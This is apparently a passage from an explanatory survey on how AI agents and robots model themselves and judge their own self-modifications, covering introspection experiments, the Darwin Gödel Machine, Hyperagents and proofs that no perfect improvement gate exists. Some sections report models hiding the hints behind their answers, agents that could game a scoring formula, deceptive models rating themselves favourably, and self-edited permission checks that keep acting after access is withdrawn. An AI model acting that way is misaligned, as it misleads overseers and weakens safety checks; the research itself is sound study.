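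Changes that look good in a partial model may do damage elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues warn that a system guided by such a model could neglect whatever the model leaves out. If the van program modelled only its planning time, it might save a few seconds by no longer checking for closed roads.

A self-model can also cover the whole program while leaving out detail. The van program may be unable to predict which route Q will return, yet still be able to establish that it will include every address. Suppose Q's last step compares its route with the parcel list and appends any missing addresses. Every route Q returns is then complete, whatever happened earlier in the search.

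Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking how programs behave, but a programmer can still write programs whose behaviour is easy to check. Suppose that Q sometimes fails to finish in the morning because it keeps swapping pairs of stops until no swap shortens the route. The van program could limit Q to 1,000 attempted swaps of at most 500 steps each, after which Q returns the best route so far. One can then establish from Q's text, without running it, that the search takes at most 500,000 steps on any list of stops. But some routes will be longer than those an unlimited search would have found.

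A gate could accept only programs that it can analyse in this way. It would reject some good programs, but its conclusions about those it accepted would be reliable. To keep this reliability through many rewrites, the agent would have to write each successor, including its gate, in the same restricted style. If a later version of Q included even one search without a limit, it might again keep the van waiting for a route.

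## How accurately existing machines model themselves

One can read a limit on Q's running time from its text because the van program put the limit there on purpose. Few existing machines can be understood so easily by reading their programs. A robot's motion also depends on friction and worn joints, and a large language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read like source code. Such machines have to learn about themselves from data, and only measurement can show how accurate the resulting self-models are.

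### Robots that model their own bodies

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University had a four-legged robot work out the layout of its own body. Its program started with eight limb parts and no information about how they fitted together. The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. The program then built 15 candidate self-models, each a simulation of a body that roughly fit the recording, and searched for the movement on which their predictions differed most. The robot performed that movement, the program revised the candidates to fit the new recording, and the cycle repeated until the robot had made 16 movements.

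The engineers compared this method with choosing the 16 movements at random, using about the same amount of computing. In 30 runs, the program found the correct layout 13 times. With random movements, it succeeded 8 times if it revised its models after each movement and 7 times if it made all the movements first. Choosing informative movements helped, but the method still failed in most runs. The engineers then took the model from the run whose candidate models agreed most, and the program used it to design 30 ways of walking in simulation. On the floor, these mostly moved the robot forward, though not exactly as far as predicted, while 30 random sequences of movements showed no such trend.

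The engineers then removed the lower part of one leg, leaving it 9.7 cm long. Starting from its old model, the program estimated the shortened leg's length with an average error of 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm with random movements. It then designed a different gait that kept the robot moving forward. At this stage the program varied only the sizes of the parts, which already narrowed the search to the right kind of damage.

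A gait is part of the program that controls the robot, so choosing a new one is a self-modification. The robot chose its gait by prediction, whereas trial and error might have taken hundreds or thousands of attempts on the physical machine. This fits the premise that an agent chooses good changes by predicting their effects. But the modelling program never changed, so the self-modification was not recursive.

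Some robots recover from damage without a self-model, by searching directly for commands that still work. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), such methods often rely on the damaged robot behaving much like a simulation of the intact one. Self-modelling can handle much larger changes but needs a lot of data. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), Hu, Chen and Lipson trained a walking robot to predict from its camera images how each command would move it. When they replaced its right hind leg with a broken one, the robot veered to the right. It collected 7,000 steps of data by moving randomly for about 30 minutes, retrained its self-model and could then walk forward again.

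The robot detected the fault because a separate network measured its actual motion, which no longer matched the predictions. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, show how misleading a self-model can be without such a comparison. They built two self-models of a simulated seven-joint arm that differed only in the placement of the joint axes. They inferred the axes from camera images for one model and from measured positions of the arm's tip for the other. Both models generated pictures of the arm that matched the camera images about equally well, yet the image-based model misplaced the tip by 34.2 mm on average and the other by only 2.5 mm. The small difference in picture quality didn't reliably indicate which model was more accurate, since changing the background from white to black reversed which one scored higher.

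Planning with the models did not expose the error either. Both models predicted that the planned commands would bring the tip to within about 0.03 mm of its target. When the arm carried them out, the tip missed by 7.6 mm with the axes inferred from images and by 2.3 mm with the measured ones. The Cornell robot had a slightly better internal warning, because its candidate models tended to disagree more when errors were larger, but the correlation was only 0.425.

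A self-model learned with outside measurements can be more accurate than the engineers' description. On a real six-joint arm, Chen and Tan's self-model misjudged the position of the tip by a median of 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated standard model. This greater accuracy didn't lead directly to better control. On the 12 targets the arm could reach with either model, the median miss was 6.0 mm with the self-model and 4.8 mm with the standard one, though the two used different planning procedures.

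### Privileged access

Researchers can check a robot's model of its own body by measuring the body. A language model's statements about itself are harder to assess because its training data contain a lot of text about language models. If a model writes that it is poor at multiplying long numbers, the statement may be true and still come from an article in the training data.

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel without watching your own behaviour, but which other people have to infer from your expression or what you tell them. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, turned this idea into a test in which a model's report about itself counts as introspection only if it is more reliable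 than anything an outside observer could work out with the same amount of computing or less.

Song and colleagues applied the test to sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) had reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature. But the sentence itself is evidence of the temperature, since a high temperature tends to produce odd wording. Song and colleagues therefore asked four models to judge the temperature behind sentences that they or other models had written. Zhang and colleagues report that the models were no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's.

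The test concerns the source of a self-report, so a model could describe itself accurately from published evaluations and still fail. A self-improving agent could use such second-hand knowledge just as well for many of its decisions. Privileged access would matter most right after a change, when all the published evaluations describe the previous version.

### Knowing what one can do

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident. Most still ranked the tasks better than chance, usually giving a higher estimate to a task they went on to solve than to one they failed. Ranking tasks correctly and estimating the chance of success accurately are separate skills.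 A model that gave every task it could solve a 90 per cent chance and every other task 80 per cent would rank them perfectly but be far too optimistic about the tasks it failed.

In another experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row. Each job paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and the researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do about half. A model that accepted every job would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which jobs it could do would earn 50 cents per offer. GPT 4.1 kept accepting most jobs and made almost no profit, even though it could see its record of failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious, accepting only about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, but it did not get better at telling which jobs it could do.

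Given their estimates, the models decided roughly as an agent that maximises expected utility would, so the losses came mainly from faulty self-models. Similarly, if the van program put Q's chance of failure at 10 per cent when the true figure was 15, it would install Q and deliver fewer parcels.

Larger and newer models were not generally better at predicting their own success, although the Claude models improved from one version to the next. Barkan and colleagues turned off the models' hidden reasoning in these two experiments to get estimates before the models attempted a task. This may have made the estimates worse. The newest models they tested were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for the models of 2026.

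Models also appear to carry some internal information about the limits of their knowledge. Zhang and colleagues cite Ferrando and colleagues (2025), who found patterns inside language models that distinguish people and things a model has information about from those it does not. Altering these patterns changed how often the model made up facts.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked language models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether a model's answer would begin with a vowel if someone asked it to name a large country. The researchers trained one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. On new kinds of questions, the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model could predict it. They concluded that the first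 model had access to information about itself that the second lacked.

Even without privileged access to itself, a model might predict its own answers better than another model would, because it resembles itself more closely. Suppose, for illustration, that one model predicts another's answers with 60 per cent accuracy when the two agree on 70 per cent of questions, and with 70 per cent accuracy when they agree on 85 per cent. A model agrees with itself on every question, so if the trend continued, it would predict itself with 80 per cent accuracy. Only a higher figure would suggest privileged access.

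Another 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues looked for such an extra advantage in 21 models. It compared the probabilities each model assigned to sentences with its answers when asked whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected from its similarity to itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, still interprets the experiments together as showing that models predict themselves better than they predict other models. Lindsey attributes this to the learned concepts a model shares with itself, and does not think it requires awareness of its own processing.

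The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, whereas Song and colleagues tested what models know about themselves without such training, and only about grammar. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a newer benchmark, supports the more favourable view. It reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies without special training, although good performance did not carry over easily from one model or task to another.

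Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the model in the 2024 experiment may simply have worked out its answer internally and then described it, which they do not count as introspection in a strong sense. This ability would still be quite useful to a self-improving agent, since it amounts to a short self-simulation of the kind Zhang and colleagues call introspection, but it would work only for decisions the model can reach without writing out its reasoning.

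Models have more trouble predicting their own choices when the situation leaves them open. Lindsey describes a test by Laine and colleagues in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would follow. All of them did only slightly better than chance.

For an agent that changes itself, it also matters whether its self-model keeps up with the changes. Some experiments are encouraging. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, mention work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to behave in particular ways, such as taking risky options, and found that the models could then describe these tendencies when asked. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision. According to Singh and colleagues, the models reported these weights accurately,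 and strict controls made it unlikely that they had inferred the weights from the questions. But the training may have stored a description of the new behaviour along with the behaviour, in which case the models weren't observing their decisions as they made them.

### Detecting one's own errors

Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 software problems that take many steps to solve, asking them to estimate their chance of success after every step and again after submitting a solution. Only four of the ten distinguished successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first step, even though they had more evidence by then. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve and more slowly on problems they failed. Several of them became better at telling successes from failures when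 asked to reflect on a submitted solution.

Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers. (The comparison relies on the benchmark's own tests, and a test that rejects correct solutions would make a model look overconfident.)

Reflection can also make matters worse. Zhang and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models sometimes reinforced a mistaken belief by reflecting on it. They also cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that language models can often recognise their own writing, and that the better they recognise it, the more strongly they favour it. An agent could likewise be too lenient when grading its successor's answers, since the successor's writing might resemble its own.

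### Reporting internal states

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect changes to their own activations. The experimenter told the model that its activations might be altered, added a pattern representing some concept, and asked whether the model noticed anything. The models sometimes detected the change and rarely reported one when there was none.

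This passes the test of privileged access, because nothing in the text reveals the change. But Singh and colleagues argue that the models may only have detected that something was unusual. They repeated the experiment with open models, since outside researchers can't alter Claude's activations. They also added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also frequently described the unusual prompts as interference with their activations. When the researchers offered "a manipulation of the text" as a third answer, Llama's accuracy was near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The original test therefore can't establish whether a model recognizes interference with its activations or only notices something unusual, though these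 results don't show which Claude was doing.

Lederman and Mahowald found a related gap, where models could detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept. Such a report is of limited use to an agent trying to repair itself, because it signals a fault without showing what to fix.

Other tests have a more basic problem, because the text already contains the answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models false information, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and measured from the activations how strongly each model held on to the correct answer. They sorted the results into three levels and asked the model to predict its own level after seeing 30 examples. Llama 3-70B was right 46 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that received only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", in the form in which they enter the network.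 It was right 50 per cent of the time. For Gemma 3-27B, the figures were 48 and 57 per cent. The classifier had more examples to learn from, so this doesn't prove that the models took the same shortcut. But a model could have matched their scores without any access to its internal states.

Language models' explanations of their own answers can be misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct option always came first in the example questions. The models learned to choose the first option but generally gave other reasons for their answers. In another experiment, models used hints planted in their prompts but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. An agent that relied on such explanations to correct a mistake could change a part of itself that had nothing to do with the mistake.

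A model may hold useful information internally that its reports omit. Zhang and colleagues cite Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, who describe an internal "J-space" in which a model recognises risks and carries out reasoning steps before it writes anything. This is evidence of unspoken reasoning, but a model can reason with internal states without having any description of them.

### What a self-improving agent would need

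An agent that accepts changes based on its own predictions most needs to predict the behaviour of a version of itself that does not exist yet. The experiments on language models were easier because the questions were about the models' present behaviour, in some cases after training had already changed it. The Cornell robot came closer to this kind of prediction when it judged new gaits before using them, but its self-model covered only its body.

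An agent deciding what to improve next may need only a rough ranking of tasks by how likely it is to succeed at them. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested could produce such a ranking. To decide whether to risk a change it can't undo, an agent needs a fairly accurate estimate of its chance of success, and the same models consistently overestimated theirs.

An agent that is bad at detecting its own errors can still manage if an outside test finds them. Coding agents that edit themselves usually work this way. Without such a test, the agent would have to rely on its own judgement of finished work, and that judgement became clearly more reliable by the end in only four of ten models.

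Reports of internal states are the least necessary as long as an agent's behaviour reveals everything that matters. They would be valuable for a change like routine R, because tests might not reveal its altered definition of "delivered". The evidence that models can give such reports is also the weakest, although one result is promising. Vaugrante and colleagues (2026), whom Zhang and colleagues cite, found that models with harmful tendencies rated themselves as more harmful, and that the ratings closely followed their behaviour. They caution against relying on these ratings alone, because a deceptive model could rate itself favourably.

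## Accepting self-changes by testing them

Current coding agents that rewrite themselves make little use of predictions about their own behaviour. Each consists of a language model and ordinary code that controls what the model reads, gives it tools such as a file editor, and runs the commands it writes. Since the agent can edit code, it can edit this part of itself. Researchers run the agent in a loop in which it changes its own code, a separate program tests the new version on a benchmark (a fixed set of automatically scored tasks), and the score determines what happens to that version.

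The van program could treat its new planner Q in the same way. It could run Q on the records of 100 past mornings and count the failures, instead of estimating Q's chance of failure from its text. If Q failed on 13 or fewer, it would still deliver more parcels than P. But a small sample can be misleading. If Q's true chance of failure is 15 per cent, Q will fail on 13 or fewer of the 100 mornings about one time in three, and the program will install a planner worse than P. With 1,000 mornings, the same mistake happens about one time in 25.

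### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied the loop to a simple coding agent. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The paper dropped the proof requirement because nobody can prove this for most changes to a real coding agent. For example, a tool for running tests sounds useful but might confuse an agent whose language model isn't suited to it.

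The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Its language model was frozen, meaning that the model's parameters stayed the same throughout and only the surrounding code could change. Each round then went as follows:

1. A fixed procedure picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
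2. The system analyses the parent's benchmark logs and writes a description of one feature to add.
3. The parent receives this description as a coding task and adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise it enters the archive and attempts 50 more tasks, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.

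The gate accepts any agent that still works, even one that scores below its parent. The score only affects how often the system edits that agent again. On the path from the first agent to the best one, the score fell twice, at rounds 4 and 56. A gate that required a higher score every time would have discarded those versions, just as a blind search discards an edit that helps only in combination with another.

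After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. Such a gap is expected when the top scorer is picked from many agents on a small sample, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. An agent that can solve 31 per cent of such tasks will score between about 24 and 37 per cent on a random 50 about two-thirds of the time.

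The edits were ones a human engineer might add. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a particular piece of text, whereas the original could only overwrite the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. These edits were useful with other models too. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used in the SWE-bench run, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the best one solved 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23 and 33 per cent.

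They also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. In one, the original agent made all the edits instead of its improved versions. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always edited the latest working version, and a single bad edit made later progress harder. The full system did better than either on both benchmarks.

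Such an agent can read all of its code, and its logs show where it failed. That is enough for it to suggest a feature, so the search isn't blind. But the agent doesn't have to predict how much the feature will help, because the benchmark measures that afterwards. The ablation with the original editor doesn't establish that better self-knowledge matters, because the improved agents also had better editing tools, which alone could make their edits more successful.

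Benchmark testing can replace prediction here because the system keeps old versions and the agent can't edit the scoring. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is better at editing itself. This is plausible when self-editing is a coding task, but later work has questioned the assumption.

### Which version should make the next edit?

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave a simpler answer than a weighted draw: let the best version so far make the next edit. Their measure of "best" also counts money and time. For a task with score s between 0 and 1, cost c in dollars and duration t in seconds, the utility is

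U = 0.5s + 0.25(1 − min(1, c/10)) + 0.25(1 − min(1, t/300))

An agent that runs out of time loses half its score. Because of how the score is weighted, an agent that solves a task for ten dollars just before the 300-second limit gets 0.5, the same as an agent that gives up immediately at no cost. Nothing suggests that the agents in the experiment exploited this, but any agent selected by a score may find ways to raise it without getting better at the task.

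Over 15 rounds, at a total cost of about 7,000 dollars, the share of 50 SWE-bench tasks that the agent solved rose from 17 to 53 per cent. Version 12 solved 44 per cent, but version 13 solved only 27. Version 14 reached 53, and the last version solved 51. The agent had a tool for summarising the records of its earlier versions, which gave it some information about its own history, but evidently not enough to predict the drop at version 13.

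In a second experiment, the agent could pass hard questions in science and mathematics to o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. On its own, with high reasoning effort, o3-mini scored 87 and 79 per cent on the two question sets, while the starting agent averaged 76 per cent across both. Several rounds of self-editing brought little improvement. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the additions meant to encourage reasoning interrupted the reasoning o3-mini would have done anyway. If so, the agent was changing the code around a component whose workings it didn't understand. The benchmark scores could show that the additions hadn't helped much, but not why.

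Editing the running program gives an agent more direct access to itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, an earlier system that replaces parts of its own code in memory. Gödel Agent has special tools for reading and adjusting its logic as it runs, which avoids the mismatch the van program had when its source file was newer than the planner it was using. It still has to find out from results whether an adjustment was any good.

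Wang, Piękos and colleagues questioned the shared assumption that a high-scoring agent is a promising one to edit. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), they judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. What they would like to know is the expected score of the best agent the clade will contain when the search ends. They estimate this from the tests so far:

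estimate = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A passed 30 of 60 tasks, but its two offspring passed only 12 of 60 each. Its clade has 54 passes in 180 attempts, or 30 per cent. Agent B passed only 24 tasks, but its offspring passed 33 and 36, which gives 93 in 180, or about 52 per cent. A search guided by individual scores favours A over B, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually edit B next. (It makes a weighted random choice, so that agents with few test results aren't written off too soon.)

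To check the idea, Wang and colleagues correlated the measure each method uses to identify promising agents with the best score later found among those agents' descendants. On SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 0.444 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent and 0.778 for the clade estimate. These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's lead over the Self-Improving Coding Agent is small (0.512 against 0.444). On Polyglot, its lead remains large even without the weighting. An agent's own score therefore only weakly predicts its descendants' success.

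The Huxley-Gödel Machine scored slightly higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine and used less than half the computing time. Both started from the same agent, which solved 40 per cent of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent in 517 processor-hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 per cent in 1,231, a difference of two tasks. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent.

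The clade estimate describes the agents' ability to improve, which is what a recursively improving agent most needs to predict about its successor. But the agents don't have this knowledge themselves; the surrounding search program collects it by letting them produce descendants and testing those. Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of the clade's future would be enough to imitate the original Gödel machine's choices. Their proof assumes that trials are repeatable and that only the final agent's score matters, so a disastrous intermediate version wastes only that attempt.

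### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can rewrite how it solves coding tasks but not the step that decides what to improve. People wrote the instructions for that step, which stay the same however good the agent becomes. This works for coding because an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at editing its own code. Getting better at writing poetry would not have that effect.

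Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this step editable. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work that the benchmark scores, and the meta agent edits the program. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier versions, the number of rounds left and an instruction to modify anything, including itself. If it changes how it analyses failures or chooses what to work on, its offspring inherit the new method. The main experiments kept the archive, the choice of parents and the scoring fixed.

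On Polyglot, the system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, going from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The two differed on other kinds of work, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's behaviour while it learns to move. The agents practised on a robot that had to walk forward, and in the final test they had to write a reward function that would make it raise its body as high as possible.

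| Version of the system | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

These are median test scores over five runs. The hyperagents' lead over the version that people adapted by hand was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows only that self-editing can replace the hand adaptation. The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers had the wrong format, and part of the early progress was learning the right one.

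Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the ability to improve carries over to new work. They took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The meta agent stayed fixed during these rounds, so the result measured the skill it already had. The original meta agent typically produced no improvement. With the transferred hyperagents, the median score rose from 0 to 0.63. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.62, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.10, so almost all of the benefit came from the transferred method of making improvements.

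The transfer seems to have helped mainly as a head start. When the system could keep editing its meta agent for 200 rounds, it reached 0.61 starting from the original agent and 0.64 starting from the transferred ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Among other changes, the meta agents had given themselves a self-model. One wrote code to record every generation's score and check whether recent scores were rising. It also noted that generation 55 had judged papers most accurately but was too harsh, whereas generation 64 was better balanced. In a later note, it recorded that generation 66 accepted 94 per cent of papers, blamed an overcorrection in the previous generation, and proposed a stricter rule. So an agent free to change how it improved began to track its past versions and why they had succeeded or failed.

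This is better evidence for the value of self-knowledge than the Darwin Gödel Machine provides, but it isn't conclusive. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the transfer to features like these after reading the code and notes, and they say their results do not yet establish improvement that accelerates or continues without limit. As with Voyager's record of its skills, a more direct test of self-knowledge would be to put false information in the notes and measure how much performance drops.

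All of these systems leave the language model itself unchanged. Laboratories that use AI systems to help train new models do change it, but people there still make many of the decisions, so their results are weaker evidence about whether an agent can safely judge its own changes.

### Why no automatic gate is perfect

A benchmark covers only some of the situations an agent will meet, so one might hope to replace it with a program that examines a proposed change and always gives the right verdict. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no such program exists. They treat agents as programs and let J(p) be the true score of program p. Their gate V takes the present program p and a candidate q, always finishes, and answers 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". Ideally it would have two properties:

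- It is sound: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p).
- It is complete: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1.

A simple score is enough for the proof. Let J(p) be 1 if p, given the input 0, eventually outputs 1, and let J(p) be 0 otherwise. Take a p that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Suppose that a sound and complete gate V exists. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that obtains its own text, runs V on p and q, and then outputs 0 if V accepts q and 1 if V rejects q.

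If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0, which is no improvement on p, so V isn't sound. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1, which is an improvement, so V isn't complete. V always finishes, so one of these must happen, and a perfect gate cannot exist.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is "close to a restatement of Rice's theorem". Once p is fixed, being better than p is a property of what q computes, and Rice's theorem already rules out a general procedure for deciding such properties. Their proof adds, for any given gate, an explicit candidate on which it fails. They also show that no program can do the seemingly easier job of finding an improvement in every list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. The generator can include one candidate that outputs 0 if the program selects it and 1 otherwise, and fill the rest of the list with copies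 of p.

Randomizing the gate doesn't help, because a gate that is right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs could be turned into one that is always right. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop a particular agent from constructing the candidate it fails on, but that candidate still exists.

The theorem only rules out having both properties for every possible program. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and there are useful gates between that and a perfect one. For example, a gate could accept only planners whose running time the van program can determine from their text. An agent that can't undo its changes is usually better off missing an improvement than accepting a bad change.

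### What a time limit restores, and what it hides

Both properties become possible if the score has a time limit. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A gate can compute this by running p for up to T steps. If the gate also limits how many proposals there are and how long each takes to generate, it can test them all and return one that scores higher than p, if any does.

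The awkward candidate is no longer a problem, because it has to run the gate before it answers. The gate simulates each candidate for up to T steps, and its own running time exceeds T. The candidate therefore misses the deadline and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

This guarantee covers only the limited score, and Moser and colleagues show how far the true score can fall despite it. Suppose the van program tests planners at night on ten recorded parcel lists and allows one minute for each, while in the morning a planner has ten minutes. The current planner produces a good route for every list but always takes two minutes, so it scores 0 in the test. Each new version becomes fast on one more list but stops producing a route for another.

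| Version | Good route within a minute (measured score) | Good route after two minutes | No route | Good routes in all (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every change even though each one makes the planner worse, because the gate can't detect routes that arrive after the first minute. None of the versions is trying to deceive it. With 2k lists, the same construction raises the measured score from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

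The sequence is artificial, and the proof doesn't show that real agents drift this way. But real benchmarks have time limits, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent halves the utility of any attempt that exceeds its limit. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally running a longer test. In the example, a test with a two-minute limit plus a little slack would reveal the loss after the first change. An agent that knew its planner needed two minutes could have predicted that a one-minute test would be misleading, so even an agent that relies on tests can use a self-model to choose them.

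### Failures that outlast the test that finds them

A version can also pass an adequate test and become unsafe later. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that decide whether an agent still has permission to act, such as by using a tool or publishing something on a user's behalf. The original programs were correct. Language models then edited them repeatedly, for example to make them cheaper to run.

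One such edit saved the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when the version number of the user's access token changed. The edited program passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that a permission could depend on a grant held elsewhere, and withdrawing that grant did not change the version number. The edited program kept acting after the permission had ended, while the original remained correct because it checked before every action.

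New tests revealed the failure, but the program sometimes kept running. The researchers followed 48 histories of edits in systems that included the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. In 22 of them, a system relying on recorded scores kept selecting an unsafe program through round 100, even though each of those archives contained a correct alternative. The unsafe program still ranked first because of the high score it had earned under the old rules. GPT-5.6 Sol had made the edits in all 22 histories.

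Rerunning the tests and replacing the old scores solved most of the problem. In a matched comparison over 60 rounds, all 48 histories ended with programs that were correct on the original tests, though separate tests with new combinations of events still found three unsafe programs. In another comparison, retesting only the versions chosen for further editing left 22 of 72 histories with an unsafe program in use, while retesting the versions to be put into use left none with a program that was unsafe on the original tests.

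A gate can even preserve a failure by correctly rejecting every proposal. If the current program and both proposed replacements fail their tests, many systems keep the current program because neither replacement passed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave two editors, GPT and Claude Sonnet, 42 failed programs each. Both proposals failed in six cases for GPT and eight for Claude Sonnet. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, while restoring the original made them safe. If no earlier version passes the current tests either, the system can pause until one does.

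Repairs also depended on which version the models started from. When three other models tried to repair the same 42 programs over six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe if the models edited the failed version, compared with one if they edited the original. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder.

With full testing from the start, the final programs were all correct and still used, on average, more than 43 per cent less computing resources to run, not counting those used for the tests. However, a self-improving agent may lack two advantages that the experiments had: a correct original to return to, and tests that the edited programs couldn't change.

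In the permission example, the shortcut was safe only while every withdrawal changed the version number. An agent whose self-model recorded that assumption could have picked out the affected programs as soon as the rules changed. Without that record, the system has to retest every version before using it, and it can find only the failures its tests cover.

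## Accepting self-changes by proving them

If an agent is judged on how well it does over its whole life, it can fully test a new way of behaving only by following it for that whole life, which leaves no time to use the result. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave this as a reason to replace slow tests with proofs of how they would turn out. His design, the Gödel machine, may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will improve its performance.

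### How the machine works

Two programs share the machine's time. The solver deals with the outside world and can start as any method at all, however crude. For the van, it would be the planner P. The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that the machine should switch to it. It works from axioms that the programmers put in at the start:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next.
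- Environment axioms limit what the outside world may do in response to the machine's outputs.
- Utility axioms define which inputs count as reward, what computing costs, and how these add up.
- Starting-code axioms give the exact contents of memory at step 1.

The last items on the list are the usual rules of arithmetic, logic and probability. The starting-code axioms have to describe a memory that contains those same axioms, which is possible by the same trick as in a quine.

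Utility is the total reward the machine can expect from the present step until its last step, T:

u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here, s is the content of the machine's memory, Env is the state of the outside world, r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the average over what the axioms allow the world to do.

The searcher runs short programs that generate proofs. Such a program can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule to earlier lines, or recording what some part of memory contains at a stated time, so it can't add an invalid step. Recording memory also keeps the self-model up to date. After many rewrites the original code may be gone, but the machine can read the code that replaced it. It skips any part of memory that would change during the reading, such as the pointer to the current instruction.

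The search ends when the machine proves a target theorem, which has this form:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

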